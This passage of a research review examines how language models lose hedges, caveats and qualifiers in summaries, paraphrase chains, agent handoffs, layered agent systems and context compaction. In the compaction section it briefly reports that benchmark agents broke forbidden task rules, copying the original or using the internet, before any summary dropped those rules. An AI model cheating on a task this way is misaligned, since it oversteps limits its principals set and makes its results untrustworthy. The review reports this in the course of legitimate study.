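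The effect of preference training therefore seems to depend on what the raters reward. Such training could plausibly make a particular model overstate certainty, but it doesn't change every model in the same direction.

Peters and Chin-Yee also suggest that preference training contributes to overgeneralization, since raters may favor answers that sound confident and widely applicable. As evidence, they note that ChatGPT-4.5, then a "research preview", overgeneralized less than most of the other new models, and they reason that a model still in development should have less of this tendency. This evidence is weak because the label doesn't show how much preference training the model had received, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a finished product, produced fewer generalized summaries than ChatGPT-4.5 did.

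### Recognizing a hedge and keeping it

A model could also drop hedges because it doesn't understand them. Du and colleagues tested this by giving Gemini 2.5 Flash 500 statements from their clinical benchmark, 100 from each of five levels of certainty, each with a short snippet of text. They defined the levels in the prompt and asked the model to quote the words that signaled the level, then name the level.

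Gemini named the right level of uncertainty 78.4% of the time. But when it rewrote the clinical documents, it kept the right level for only 46% of the statements that survived in its summaries and 39% of those in its patient versions. Du and colleagues conclude that the problem is more the model's failure to prioritize preserving uncertainty than an inability to recognize it.

Gemini's pattern of errors supports the view that models strengthen claims because they misread hedges. It did best on plain negations and worst on "possibly present", which is easy to confuse with "probably present", a mistake that would turn a "possible" into a "likely". In the benchmark's rewrites, though, hedges disappeared far more often than they shifted to a neighboring level, which misreading "possible" as "likely" can't explain.

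Still, the two percentages aren't directly comparable. The recognition test asked the model about one condition in a short snippet, while the rewriting prompts gave it a whole document and no definitions. A person who can define "cannot exclude" might also overlook it in a long note. Giving the model up to five snippets at once did not lower its accuracy, but five snippets are much easier to handle than a full hospital record.

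The two tests were also scored differently. In the recognition test, the model chose from five labels, so a correct answer could not be missed because of its wording. The benchmark may have missed everyday hedges in the rewriting test, which could explain some of the gap. Because some of the benchmark's labels are wrong, the 78.4% figure may also understate how well Gemini recognized hedges.

A fairer test would have the model summarize a set of statements and judge the certainty of those same statements. After Gemini had turned "possible pneumonia" into "pneumonia", the researchers could show it the original sentence in its full document and ask how certain the diagnosis was. A correct answer would show that the model could recognize the hedge but had dropped it anyway. The published figures compare only overall rates on the two tasks, not results for the same statements.

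Models are less reliable at choosing hedges. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, studied how 13 models hedged their own answers to questions. They estimated a model's internal confidence by asking the same question repeatedly and counting how often the new answers contradicted the first. They then calculated the model's average confidence when it used each hedge.

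The confidence behind a given hedge varied between sets of questions, and different hedges often had similar average confidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash distinguished hedged from unhedged sentences much more consistently than it distinguished one hedge from another. Its ranking of hedges from least to most confident had a correlation of 0.86 across tasks when unhedged sentences were included, but only 0.39 when they were excluded. This might explain why a paraphrase replaces "possible" with "likely", but it is a poor explanation for dropped hedges.

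### The conflict over temperature

If models lost hedges through random word choice, lowering the temperature should help. Two studies tested this and appear to disagree.

| | Peters and Chin-Yee | Belem and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Summarize an abstract | Paraphrase one scientific sentence or rewrite it as news |
| Models | Released 2023 to early 2025 | Five smaller or older models, run in spring 2026 |
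| Settings compared | 0 and 0.7 | 0 and 1 (without the least likely words) |
| Measure | Any generic, present-tense claim or recommendation | Any change in certainty, according to a judge model |
| Result at temperature 0 | Odds of a generalized conclusion 76% lower | Certainty changed more often, by 9–20% |

Peters and Chin-Yee's result is based on 400 summaries at temperature 0. They tabulate counts only for temperature 0.7 and the chat websites, so readers can't tell from the tables how much any single model improved.

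The studies' different measures could explain their conflicting results. Suppose an abstract says that a treatment "may reduce pain". Peters and Chin-Yee would count a summary that says it "reduced pain" as restricted because it is in the past tense, even though it is more certain than the source. If the summary kept "may reduce pain", they would count it as generalized despite the hedge. They note that many of the overgeneralized claims they found contained hedges such as "may" and "suggests". If temperature 0 led to more past-tense summaries with fewer hedges, both studies could be right.

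The tasks might also matter. At temperature 0, a model always picks the most probable next word. In a summary, that may often be the word used in the abstract, which would keep the original scope. But Belem and colleagues told the models either to avoid the source's phrases or to write like a *New York Times* journalist, and the most probable wording may then be a stock phrase such as "Researchers have found". No one has directly tested either explanation. Scoring the same outputs for both scope and certainty at several temperatures would be an easy way to check them.

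Random word choice is a poor explanation for lost hedges. Du and colleagues found many losses even though they ran all their rewrites at temperature 0. Most of the extra changes that Belem and colleagues found at that setting made claims more certain, which suggests that the confident wording was often the model's most probable output.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

The most useful missing experiment would run the same rewriting task on one model before and after preference training. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have done this for summaries or paraphrases. The comparison would work best with a model already trained to follow instructions, because one fresh from initial training may continue a text instead of summarizing it.

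Researchers would give the model's versions from before and after preference training the same hedged and unhedged sentences, with the same prompts and length limits. If only the later version strengthened claims, preference training would be the likely cause. If the earlier version strengthened them just as often, the cause would have to lie in the text or example answers it had already learned from. Varying the length limit and requested style within each version would show how much these two factors contribute.

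A second step would be to train two copies of the earlier version on pairs of summaries that differ only in their hedges. The preferred summaries would keep the source's "may" for one copy and drop it for the other. If the two copies then treated hedges differently when summarizing reports they had never seen, this would show that preferences can cause models to drop hedges. Finding out whether they actually did would require examining developers' preference data.

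## What happens when a summary is summarized again

A journal abstract can become a press release, then a news story, then one line in a director's weekly digest. Language models make it easy to add steps to such a chain. Each step uses only the output of the one before, so a "may" dropped early stays missing unless a later step happens to restore it.

The models' loss rates in the previous sections come from summarizing a text once. With repeated summarizing, total losses could keep growing if each round puts every surviving hedge at risk again, or level off if the first round removes most of the hedges that would ever be lost.

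### A model with two probabilities

Suppose that on each pass a hedged claim loses its hedge with probability a, and an unhedged claim gains one with probability b. If h is the share of claims with a hedge before the pass, the share afterward is

h(1 − a) + (1 − h)b.

The first term counts the hedges that survive and the second counts the ones that the pass adds. The share stops changing when losses and additions balance, which happens at p = b/(a + b). Every pass multiplies the distance from p by 1 − a − b, so after n passes the share is

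p + (h − p)(1 − a − b)ⁿ.

The table starts with 100 hedged claims and 100 unhedged ones, and uses a = 0.20 and b = 0.02.

| Passes | Hedged, of 100 that started hedged | Hedged, of 100 that started unhedged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80 | 2 |
| 2 | 64 | 4 |
| 3 | 52 | 5 |
| 5 | 35 | 6 |
| 10 | 17 | 8 |
| 20 | 10 | 9 |

If passes never added hedges, 33 of the first 100 would still have one after five passes, so the additions make little difference at first. They matter more over a long chain because they determine where the share settles, here at about 9%. By then the two columns are almost equal, and a reader who finds a hedge in the final text can infer almost nothing about whether the source had one.

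The model makes three assumptions that don't hold in real chains of summaries: that all hedges are equally likely to be dropped, that the risk is the same on every pass, and that a hedge is either present or absent.

### Five paraphrases in a row

Belem and colleagues had each of their five smaller models paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase its own paraphrase, up to five times. They compared every version with the original. After one pass, 20% of Claude Haiku 4.5's X-ray sentences expressed more certainty than the original, and after five passes 40% did. The share of sentences that expressed more certainty typically grew by 13–20 percentage points from the first pass to the fifth. The share that expressed less certainty stayed about the same, at under 15% for every model except Llama 3.3.

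Some hedges weakened gradually over successive summaries. A radiologist had written that there "could be" tiny collections of fluid around the lungs. In one version they "may be present", and in a later one they "are present". In another chain, a cloudy area that "could represent an early pneumonia" became one that "suggested" an abnormality and then one that was evidence of it. An editor comparing any two neighboring versions might see nothing wrong.

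The losses compound, but more slowly than they would at a constant rate. If every unchanged sentence had a 20% chance of becoming more certain on each pass, 67% would have done so after five passes (1 − 0.8⁵). Reversals are unlikely to explain the slower growth, because in the two language models that the researchers traced sentence by sentence, X-ray sentences that had become more certain rarely went back.

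The choice of sentences partly explains why the observed rate was 40% rather than the predicted 67%. Only half of the 800 X-ray sentences were originally uncertain, and "The right lung is clear" can't become much more certain. If, in the extreme case, only the 400 uncertain sentences could be strengthened, a first-pass rate of 20% overall would be 40% among those sentences. Five independent passes would then strengthen 92% of them, or 46% of the whole set, which is fairly close to the observed 40%. Some of the strengthening probably came from the other 400, but 67% is clearly too high a prediction for this sample.

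The judge's mistakes may matter too. Some of the first 20% are probably false alarms. The judge compares every version with the original, so false alarms recur at a similar rate on each pass instead of adding up.

Some hedges are also more easily lost than others. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that summaries of Japanese YouTube videos tended to lose conversational hedges, while formal hedges were more likely to remain and in some conditions became slightly more common. The effect depended on what other input the model received. If the same pattern holds when summaries are summarized again, the first pass removes many of the conversational hedges, and those left for later passes are harder to remove. This is a natural guess, but the study covered only one pass.

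For the scientific sentences, by contrast, most of the change came in the first paraphrase, after which the shares of strengthened and weakened sentences both leveled off. This is a little surprising, because the prompt told the model to avoid copying phrases, so it could not leave the text unchanged on later passes. One pass may be enough to put a scientific finding into the model's own wording, at roughly the confidence the model tends to use, so that further rewriting changes that confidence little. X-ray reports are more heavily hedged, so later passes may have more hedges left to remove. Belem and colleagues suggest this heavier hedging as a possible contributor but don't claim to have shown it.

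The plateau also doesn't show how much stronger sentences became, because each sentence counts as strengthened only once. The researchers plotted the judge's full range of scores, which shifted toward greater certainty between the first and fifth passes in all their tasks, including the scientific ones. Some sentences that already counted as strengthened had probably become stronger still.

### A hundred passes and a common tone

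*Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, February 2026) has the longest chains that anyone has tested for changes in certainty. It used one model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, at a temperature of 1. Each pass was a new call with no memory of earlier ones, prompted to "share the important parts of this information with the next AI agent". After 100 passes, a final prompt asked for a version for a human reader. In all five studies, the researchers ran every chain 100 times.

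In the second study, which is about certainty, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten texts of 55–60 words about artificial sweeteners and weight, ranging from extremely hedged to extremely confident. In the first, sweeteners "might be considered by some as potential substitutes for sugar". In the tenth, weight loss is "a biological certainty" and questioning it is "pure delusion". They scored assertiveness from 0 to 10 at the start and after every tenth pass.

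The texts began with assertiveness scores from 2.4 to 7.2 and ended close to 4.4. The gap between the highest and lowest average shrank from 4.81 points to 0.60. The four most hedged texts rose by 0.51 to 1.78 points, and the five most assertive fell by 1.29 to 2.60. Texts that began assertive still finished slightly higher (about 4.54) than those that began hedged (about 4.29), but the difference is too small to be useful to a reader. The published effect size implies that a random final text from the more assertive half of the original range would be more assertive than one from the other half only about 62% of the time.

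This is the pattern in the last row of the table above, with scores settling near the middle of the scale instead of near zero. Ghafouri and Ferrara also think that the chain acts more strongly on overconfidence than on excessive hedging, because the three most assertive texts lost 2.27 points on average while the two most hedged gained 1.70. But the assertive texts had further to move, since the most assertive started 2.8 points above the settling point of 4.4 and the most hedged started 2.0 below it. A process that moved every text the same fraction of the way to 4.4 would produce the same asymmetry.

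The result has some limits when applied to real reports. After scoring the starting texts, the researchers didn't score again until the tenth pass, so the study can't show what happens in the first three or four passes, the ones that matter in most workplaces. The ten texts also differ in more than tone, although the researchers describe their factual content as identical. The seventh claims that sweeteners cause weight loss, while the third claims only that they may help people eat fewer calories. A model asked for the important parts could also reasonably leave out "pure delusion" even if it had no tendency toward moderate confidence.

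The movement in both directions doesn't necessarily conflict with the results of Belem and colleagues, whose models mostly strengthened claims. Few scientists or radiologists write anything like the tenth text. If real reports are mostly less confident than a model's usual writing, moving them toward that level of confidence will mostly strengthen their claims.

### What else disappeared along the way

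In their first study, Ghafouri and Ferrara followed 26 details in an invented news article about a city's plan to renovate its libraries. After 100 passes, 8.8 remained on average, and the article had shrunk from 195 words to about 50. Most of the loss came in the first 20 passes. Half of the hedges were gone after one pass. The city's name survived in every run. The final rewrite for a human reader did not restore anything that had been lost.

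The figure for hedges is weaker evidence than it seems, because the article contained only two: "likely to increase", about the budget, and the mayor's "acknowledged concerns", which is closer to a caveat. The details that Ghafouri and Ferrara label as claims, such as the unrealistic timeline, disappeared as fast as the hedges. This doesn't fit their suggestion that claims lost their hedges and remained as plain assertions. A summary that drops a claim along with its hedge leaves out information but doesn't overstate the claim.

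The omission was uneven, though. The researchers quizzed people who had read the final versions, and 88% knew what share of residents supported the project, but only 1% could identify the councilman who had voted against it. The original article had a paragraph about him, which included a reason to expect the project to go over budget.

Dissenting views also survived poorly in the third study. The source was a balanced text that attributed three views on data privacy to the people who hold them. After 100 passes, the texts retained an average of 0.91 views out of three, and 59% still acknowledged that every option had a drawback. Words like "frameworks" and "pillars" replaced phrases like "one perspective". The 0.91 figure comes from keyword counts, which could have missed views that survived in different words. But a language model that rated the texts also found a large shift from attributed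 opinions to impersonal structure, which would make it harder for a reader to tell who believed what.

The fourth study shows that how well an argument survives depends on what other arguments are in the text. Ghafouri and Ferrara compared arguments that people tend to find strong with valid but less compelling ones, on housing and on campus speakers. Both kinds survived about equally well when each argument was alone in a text. When all four arguments on an issue shared a text, the strong ones kept 25% of their key terms and the weak ones 14%. The environmental case for denser housing kept 34% alone and 14% alongside the other three arguments. Caveats usually share a text with a more striking main finding, so they may well fare worse in the same way, although nobody has tested that.

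The fifth study, on emotion, has one result that bears on warnings. Posts written in an anxious tone were still recognizably anxious in 96% of runs after 100 passes. After one more pass, with a different instruction to prepare them for a human reader, the figure fell to 27%, and most of the rest sounded hopeful. Anyone who audits a chain by reading only the messages between models could therefore miss the pass that changes the tone most.

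For the sweetener texts, readers preferred the common tone of the final versions to the tone of either original, even where the source had called the link to weight "speculative". About 200 people took part in each reader study. On a seven-point scale for how appropriate a text's confidence was, the hedged original scored 3.72 and its final version 4.74. The assertive original scored 3.65 and its final version 4.41.

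### Chains of translation and rephrasing

Other experiments with long chains have measured the loss of facts instead of certainty. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small open models translate short documents from English into another language and back 100 times. The texts lost facts slowly when the other language was French and quickly when it was Thai. In one chain through Thai, the original news item described a lorry driver fined after his load fell on a passing car. In the tenth version a bus paid the fine, and in the hundredth a small car received compensation after an explosion. When the researchers had the models rephrase English text while preserving its full meaning, facts still disappeared steadily, with no clear sign of leveling off by the hundredth pass.

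Restrictive prompts and a low temperature both slowed the loss of facts. With the temperature close to 0, a Llama model translating through French lost a few facts in the first two rounds and then almost none. At a temperature of 1, it kept losing facts through the last round.

That may still be compatible with Belem and colleagues' finding that temperature 0 made certainty change more often, because they measured a single pass rather than a chain. At temperature 0 a model gives nearly the same output whenever it receives the same input, so once it returns a text unchanged, later passes should hardly change it. A low temperature could therefore produce a larger shift toward confidence on the first pass and hardly any after that. Nobody appears to have tested this by tracking certainty through chains at several temperatures.

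Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2025) studied how repeated rewriting pulls a text's properties toward particular levels in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*. According to Mohamed and colleagues, the study tracked toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length. It is a precedent for the idea that chains of rewrites settle at a level of their own, but it provides no direct evidence on hedges.

### A relay that loses almost nothing

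The strongest counter-evidence comes from *Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, July 2026), which found that repeated handoffs need not damage a message at all. Zeng generated short task briefs that each contained twelve facts, such as who owned a job, when it was due, which step had to come first and what was forbidden. A model read the brief and wrote a complete handoff message for the next model call, which saw only that message and wrote its own, and so on for six handoffs. A grading model then answered twelve questions from the message alone, and a program checked its answers against the original facts.

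With DeepSeek-v4-flash, a strong model, at least 97.3% of the facts survived all six handoffs, whatever the format of the message. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is small enough to run on an ordinary graphics card, between 61% and 82% survived. Having the strong model first analyze which item was most urgent made its messages 24–53% longer but changed the share of facts that survived by less than two percentage points.

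Zeng compared five formats. For each one, the table shows how a 14-day deadline might be written and how many facts the small model kept under a stricter test, which counted a fact only if its original wording appeared in the message.

| Format | Example | Kept after 1 handoff | Kept after 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free prose | The migration is due in 14 days. | 87.3% | 70.7% |
| Prose, with an instruction to convey every fact and copy names, numbers and codes exactly | The migration is due in 14 days. | 94.7% | 81.5% |
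| JSON, a data format, here with six fixed headings such as "people" and "constraints" | constraints: "due in 14 days" | 84.2% | 80.0% |
| Triples (subject, relation, object) | migration, is due in, 14 days | 83.0% | 64.5% |
| Key-value lines, with labels the model chooses | deadline_days: 14 | 72.5% | 59.3% |

Small models have trouble turning prose into a rigid structure, so JSON and key-value lines lost a good deal at the first handoff. After that, JSON barely changed, while free prose and triples continued to lose facts. Zeng suggests that JSON was stable because fixed headings give each fact a set place, but notes that the reason may instead be that models saw a lot of JSON in training. For a strong model, the format matters little. Prose with an added instruction kept every fact, in shorter messages than JSON.

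Zeng also planted an error by having a program replace the name of a job's owner with a wrong one after the small model's third handoff. Three handoffs later, the wrong name remained in 83–100% of chains, depending on the format, with no detectable harm to the other eleven facts. No model could have corrected the name, because nothing else in the brief implied the right one. For the same reason, later models usually can't restore a missing "may". If the first summary turns "may reduce leaks" into "reduces leaks", even perfectly faithful later summaries will repeat "reduces leaks".

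### Why facts can survive when hedges don't

Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains kept about a third of the details, while Zeng's strong relay kept nearly all of them. Both sets of details were largely names, numbers and dates, so the type of fact can't be the main reason for the difference. The instructions differed more. Zeng told the model to give the complete handoff every time, whereas Ghafouri and Ferrara asked for the important parts, which encourages the model to drop something on every pass. The chains also differed in length and model, but length alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because most of the details in the library article disappeared within 20 passes.

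Zeng explains earlier failures in a similar way. In a study by Ao and colleagues that Zeng cites, accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages of delegation. Zeng thinks such collapses happen when each stage has to transform the content, as summarizing does by definition, and need not happen when each stage only has to pass the content on intact.

The instruction is only part of the explanation, though. Belem and colleagues asked for paraphrases, which should keep everything, and the X-ray sentences still became more certain with each pass. Hedges, unlike deadlines, can be swapped for phrases that mean nearly the same thing. Changing "14 days" to "15 days" makes the message wrong, and both a model and a program can detect the error. But a strict reader might accept a change from "could be" to "may be", and might then accept the next one. Zeng's briefs contained no hedges, and the twelve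 questions had exact answers, so the 97.3% figure doesn't apply to hedges.

Other qualifiers resemble Zeng's facts more closely. "The seal failed in the only pump that ran above 80 °C" and "12 pumps at one plant" are both discrete statements with a number in them. A strong model told to pass on everything would probably keep them. Zeng's prohibitions, such as a ban on reversing a database change, are already similar to caveats. Researchers could easily rerun the relay with hedges, caveats and status notes among the twelve facts, once with an instruction to pass on everything and once with a word limit. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have done so.

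### People retelling stories

Psychologists have studied chains of human retelling since Frederic Bartlett's *Remembering* (1932). Bartlett found that people who retell a story tend to "rationalize" the parts that make no sense to them by inventing causes. That would suggest a drift toward the ordinary, somewhat like the drift toward a common tone in Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains.

Breithaupt, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Fact vs. Affect in the Telephone Game*, found something different. They wrote three short stories, each about a person in a difficult situation, and gave each story seven endings, from predictable to very surprising. Readers' median surprise ratings ranged from 1.0 to 6.1 on a scale from 0 to 7. Other people then retold the stories in chains of three, and new readers rated the retellings. In total, 2,389 people took part in the experiment and a repeat with shorter stories.

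The retellers preserved the level of surprise quite accurately in both dull and startling stories, often even when they had dropped or changed the event that caused the surprise. Breithaupt and colleagues conclude that people register how surprising a story is and try to surprise their own audience to the same degree.

The experiment doesn't show that people treat certainty as they treat surprise. If they did, a human chain could drop every "may" from a report and still leave the last reader suitably doubtful. But hedges are seldom central to a report in the way that surprise is central to many stories, and three retellings are too few to show where a long chain would settle. Instructions also affect what people pass on. Breithaupt and colleagues mention an earlier study in which retellers amplified the risk warnings on medical labels when the researchers had prompted them to pay attention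 to risk.

The studies of press releases and news show how certainty changes from one kind of writing to another, but the people at each stage have different jobs. According to Belem and colleagues, earlier research has not isolated how certainty changes when people do the same rewriting task one after another. Without that research, there is no human figure to compare with Claude Haiku 4.5's rise from 20% to 40%.

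## Loss of caveats in layered agent systems

In a layered system of AI agents, a coordinating agent splits a task among worker agents, collects their reports and condenses them into one result for a person or another coordinator. Each step therefore merges several reports, whereas each chain in the previous section carried a single text.

Two recent designs work roughly this way. In *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026), the coordinator of each subtask decides when it has enough reports, stops any work it no longer needs and writes a summary that refers to the evidence. It marks the subtask as resolved or unresolved, and if it runs out of time, it passes on the remaining gaps along with the findings. *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (2026) describes a system for a mine's control room, in which a coordinator sends staff's questions to specialist agents and combines the answers. Each reply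 cites the calls to other agents that produced it, so staff can trace its source. The citations don't show how sure any of those agents were.

### A thousand reports in 500 words

Suppose every report and every digest is 500 words long, and each coordinator condenses ten of them. With three levels of coordinators, 1,000 workers report to 100 coordinators, who report to ten, who report to one. The person who reads the last coordinator's digest sees 500 words condensed from 500,000 words of worker reports.

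| Digest | Reports it covers | Words per report, if shared equally |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First level | 10 | 50 |
| Second level | 100 | 5 |
| Third level | 1,000 | 0.5 |

In general, with b reports per coordinator, k levels and digests of d words, each original report gets d/bᵏ words at the top.

A summary of the Harwick report on pump seals takes about 25 words with its hedge, caveat and status note, so a first-level coordinator has room for all three. A second-level coordinator has five words, which is enough for "Seal may reduce pump leaks" but not for the failure above 80 °C, and a third-level coordinator has no room for any of it.

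Real coordinators divide space unequally among reports. The one at the top could fill a 500-word digest with 20 findings of 25 words each, including their qualifiers, and leave out the other 980 reports, or it could include 100 five-word claims without qualifiers. Every qualifier it keeps takes space from other claims, and even a digest made up entirely of ten-word caveats would hold only 50.

A summary can save a lot of space by giving counts. For example, "Nine in ten plants reported fewer leaks; a third of the figures are unchecked" covers all 1,000 reports in 14 words and includes the share of figures that are unchecked. Counts work for a qualifier that many reports share, but not for one that appears in a single report, such as a warning about a rare and dangerous failure.

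This loss from limited space is separate from the gradual loss in a chain. If each pass removed a fifth of the hedges, as in the earlier example, about half would survive three passes if the digests had room for them. These digests are too short, so even coordinators that never strengthened a claim would have to drop most qualifiers or most reports.

### Facts, rules and doubt

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have counted how many hedges survive as information passes through a layered agent system. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) shows that ordinary summarizing can keep a claim but drop the note that it is unverified.

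Four other studies examine specific points where qualifiers could disappear. *The Decomposition Tax* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studies mathematics problems passed from one stage to the next. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) studies notes that agents leave for their successors. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examines the summaries that agents write of their own work during long tasks. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) compares ways of telling the next agent how unsure the previous agent was.

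| Study | What could get lost | Closest kind of qualifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bu and colleagues | Relationships between the numbers in a problem | Scope limit |
| Liu | Rules that an agent had worked out | Caveat that emerges from several reports |
| Salle and colleagues | Instructions and prohibitions | Caveat |
| *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* | An agent's doubt about its own answer | Hedge |

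Only the last of these measured uncertainty. The other three measured facts or rules, so their results can suggest where qualifiers are at risk and which remedies are worth trying, but not how often hedges are lost. An agent that lacks a necessary fact usually fails at its task, so a researcher can detect the loss from the score, but an agent that never received the word "may" can carry on as normal.

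### Handoffs that drop the connections

Bu and colleagues split mathematics problems among three or four calls to the same model. The first call received the problem and wrote a message, and each later call received only the previous call's message. In a second version, every later call also received the original problem. The researchers named the difference in accuracy between the two versions the "decomposition tax".

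The largest drop in accuracy was 40.5 percentage points. Gemma-3-12B, a small open model from Google, solved 55.5% of 200 problems when the later stages saw the problem as well as the messages, but 15.0% when they saw only the messages. In a single call with no stages, it solved 79.5%. All 21 models in the study were open models with at most 24 billion parameters, but newer ones also lost accuracy, including Gemma-4-12B, which lost 37.0 points.

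Much of the loss came from how the researchers worded one stage's instruction. In the "condensing" version, they asked for "the numerical quantities given and exactly what is asked". In the "preserving" version, they also asked for "every relationship stated between them". Suppose a problem says that Ann has 12 apples and Ben has three more than half as many. A model that followed the condensing instruction literally could pass on the 12 and the three without the relationship between them, and the next stage could not work out how many apples Ben has.

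The researchers also varied whether the stage wrote a list or prose. The table shows how many percentage points Gemma-3-12B lost in a three-stage version.

| Instruction | Prose | List |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Condensing | 11.5 | 36.5 |
| Preserving | 4.5 | 7.0 |

When the output was a list, the extra clause reduced the loss for all nine models on this set of problems and for three of four models on another set.

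The other remedy was to show the original problem again to a later stage, which worked best right after the condensing handoff. In one arrangement, restoring the problem to every later stage raised Gemma-3-12B's accuracy by 25.0 points, and restoring it only to the stage after the loss raised it by 23.5. Restoring it only to the stage before the loss lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. All seven models in this test did better when the problem was restored after the loss than before it. Three models gained nothing when the researchers masked almost every word of the restored problem, so the extra length of the prompt doesn't explain the benefit.

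A scope limit is similar to a relationship in a mathematics problem, since "leaks fell by a third" is incomplete without "in 12 pumps". A coordinator that asks its workers for "key findings and recommendations" will probably lose scope limits for the same reason that the condensing instruction lost relationships. The loss may be smaller than it was in mathematics. On the one task outside mathematics that Bu and colleagues could measure cleanly, the tax was smaller in all four comparisons.

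Restoring the source may also help less with hedges than with numbers, because a model can't solve the problem without the relationship but can write a fluent digest without "may". The single-pass studies found that models often drop hedges even when they have the full source.

### Notes written from notes

Coordinators above the first level read digests instead of reports. Liu measured how much working this way hurts performance in 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules. In one, an agent faces two dials, two buttons and four lamps, and has to discover that two of the lamps show how to set the dials. Each world's rules can be stated in 300 characters. A fairly weak model reached the goal in 95.8% of attempts when it was given such a statement and in 0.6% when it wasn't.

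Agents played eight lives in each world, under several arrangements. In the basic chain, a new agent played each life and left its successor a note of at most 300 characters, based on the note it had inherited and its own life. In a second chain, the notes had the same limit, but the writer could also consult the record of every earlier life. The table gives the average marks in the last four lives for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, on the ten worlds where it lost the most.

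| What each agent had to go on | Marks |
| --- | --- |
| Short note written from the previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| Short note written from the full record | 3.47 |
| The full record itself | 4.29 |
| Its own memory of every earlier life | 4.24 |

The basic chain scored 2.59 marks lower than a single agent with its own memory. Letting writers consult the record recovered 1.82 of those marks, or 70%. GPT-6 Astra recovered 82% of its loss, but GPT-5.6 Terra, a weaker model, recovered 40%. Terra lost about as many marks from summarizing once as from summarizing summaries.

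Choosing the worlds with the greatest losses may have exaggerated the benefit, since some of those losses were probably bad luck. Across all 56 worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol recovered 0.39 of 0.64 marks, or 61%. So for the two stronger models, most of the loss came from writing notes from notes, and access to the record removed most of it.

Liu's explanation is that a note contains what its writer has already understood. Some rules become apparent only when an agent compares several lives, and an observation that seems pointless after one life never gets into the note. The basic chain kept conclusions well but was poor at reaching new ones. If a note by GPT-6.1 Sol stated a fact correctly, the next note did too 89% of the time, but the next note supplied a missing fact only 14% of the time.

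Something similar could happen to caveats in a hierarchy. Suppose ten plants each report that a pump seal failed above 80 °C, and each plant reports to a different coordinator. Each coordinator receives one report of a failure among ten reports and might reasonably leave it out as a fluke. The coordinator above them would then receive ten digests that mention no failures, although the original reports together contained a clear warning. This is an inference, since Liu tested a chain, not a branching system. But a coordinator that could read the original reports might notice the pattern.

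In the earlier example, a single coordinator might be able to read all 1,000 reports. They come to perhaps 670,000 tokens, the word fragments in which developers measure text, and some recent models accept about a million at once. Reading them all directly would eliminate the digests of digests, but the coordinator could still write only 500 words.

Asking for a better note helped much less than giving access to the record. GPT-6.1 Sol's successors scored 1.65 with the ordinary request and about the same, 1.57, when the writer had to keep a ledger of what it had confirmed, ruled out and left open. With a limit of 1,500 characters, they scored 3.83 without extra requirements and 3.49 when the writer had to mark which rules it had verified and record what it couldn't explain.

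These requests are close to asking for status notes. The scores measure how well the next agent played, but not whether the labels survived or would have stopped a reader from relying on an unverified rule, so they don't show that status notes are useless. The change that worked was allowing longer notes, which raised the score from 1.65 to 3.83 with the ordinary request. Liu thinks the longer notes had room for raw observations as well as conclusions.

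### An agent's summary of its own work

A worker agent can lose a qualifier before it reports to anyone. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long task fills most of the window, the software around the agent usually replaces the history with a summary, and the agent continues from there. This process, called compaction, can happen dozens of times in one task.

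Salle and colleagues looked at what these summaries omit. In one of their benchmarks, an agent has to recreate an existing program without seeing its source code. It must not copy the original, use the internet or submit anything derived from the original. These rules are in the first message. After a compaction, the agent can still read its own files, but it knows the rules only if the summary repeats them.

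On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules (about a third), the tenth omitted 1.93, and the thirtieth omitted 2.65. The summarizer had been explicitly told to include "constraints, or preferences that should persist".

| Model | Rules missing per summary, of 3 | Summaries missing all 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |

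The researchers attribute the rise in omissions over successive summaries to compounding, because a later summary can't restore a rule that an earlier one dropped. Compounding is surely part of the cause, but the models also compacted at different rates. At the lowest setting, GPT-5.3-Codex averaged about 28 compactions per run across the benchmarks and Claude Opus 4.6 about five, so the averages for later summaries probably come mostly from the models that omit the most. The figure for the thirtieth summary is close to GPT-5.3-Codex's overall average. The rise therefore overstates how fast any one model loses rules.

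Losing the rules also doesn't explain why some agents broke them, since the cheating began before the first compaction. An agent that is already cheating may be less likely to repeat the rules in its summary.

In real coding sessions, the losses were smaller but fell on similar instructions. Salle and colleagues examined 44 sessions between people and coding agents and found 269 instructions that still applied when a compaction occurred. The next summary kept 81% of them. It lost 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. The researchers suggest that models record the information required to continue, and an agent can continue without a record of what it must not do.

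A caveat recorded only in a worker's history is at risk for much the same reason as the three rules, though the study didn't test this. Suppose a worker learns in its first hour that a data file is preliminary, and the warning appears only in its history. After five compactions, the file is still on the disk, but the warning may be gone. The worker could then report the figures without the caveat and not know that it had left one out.

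In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found much heavier losses. They placed an instruction in the first message of long conversations from existing datasets, and the methods they tested kept it only 17% of the time on average. Two methods that don't ask a language model for a summary almost never kept it, while GPT-5.4 mini kept it between 6.7% and 98% of the time, depending on the setting. Most of the models were small, and the instruction often had little to do with the conversation around it. In the real coding sessions, by contrast, the researchers counted only instructions that still applied to the work in progress. This may explain much of the gap between 17% and 81%.

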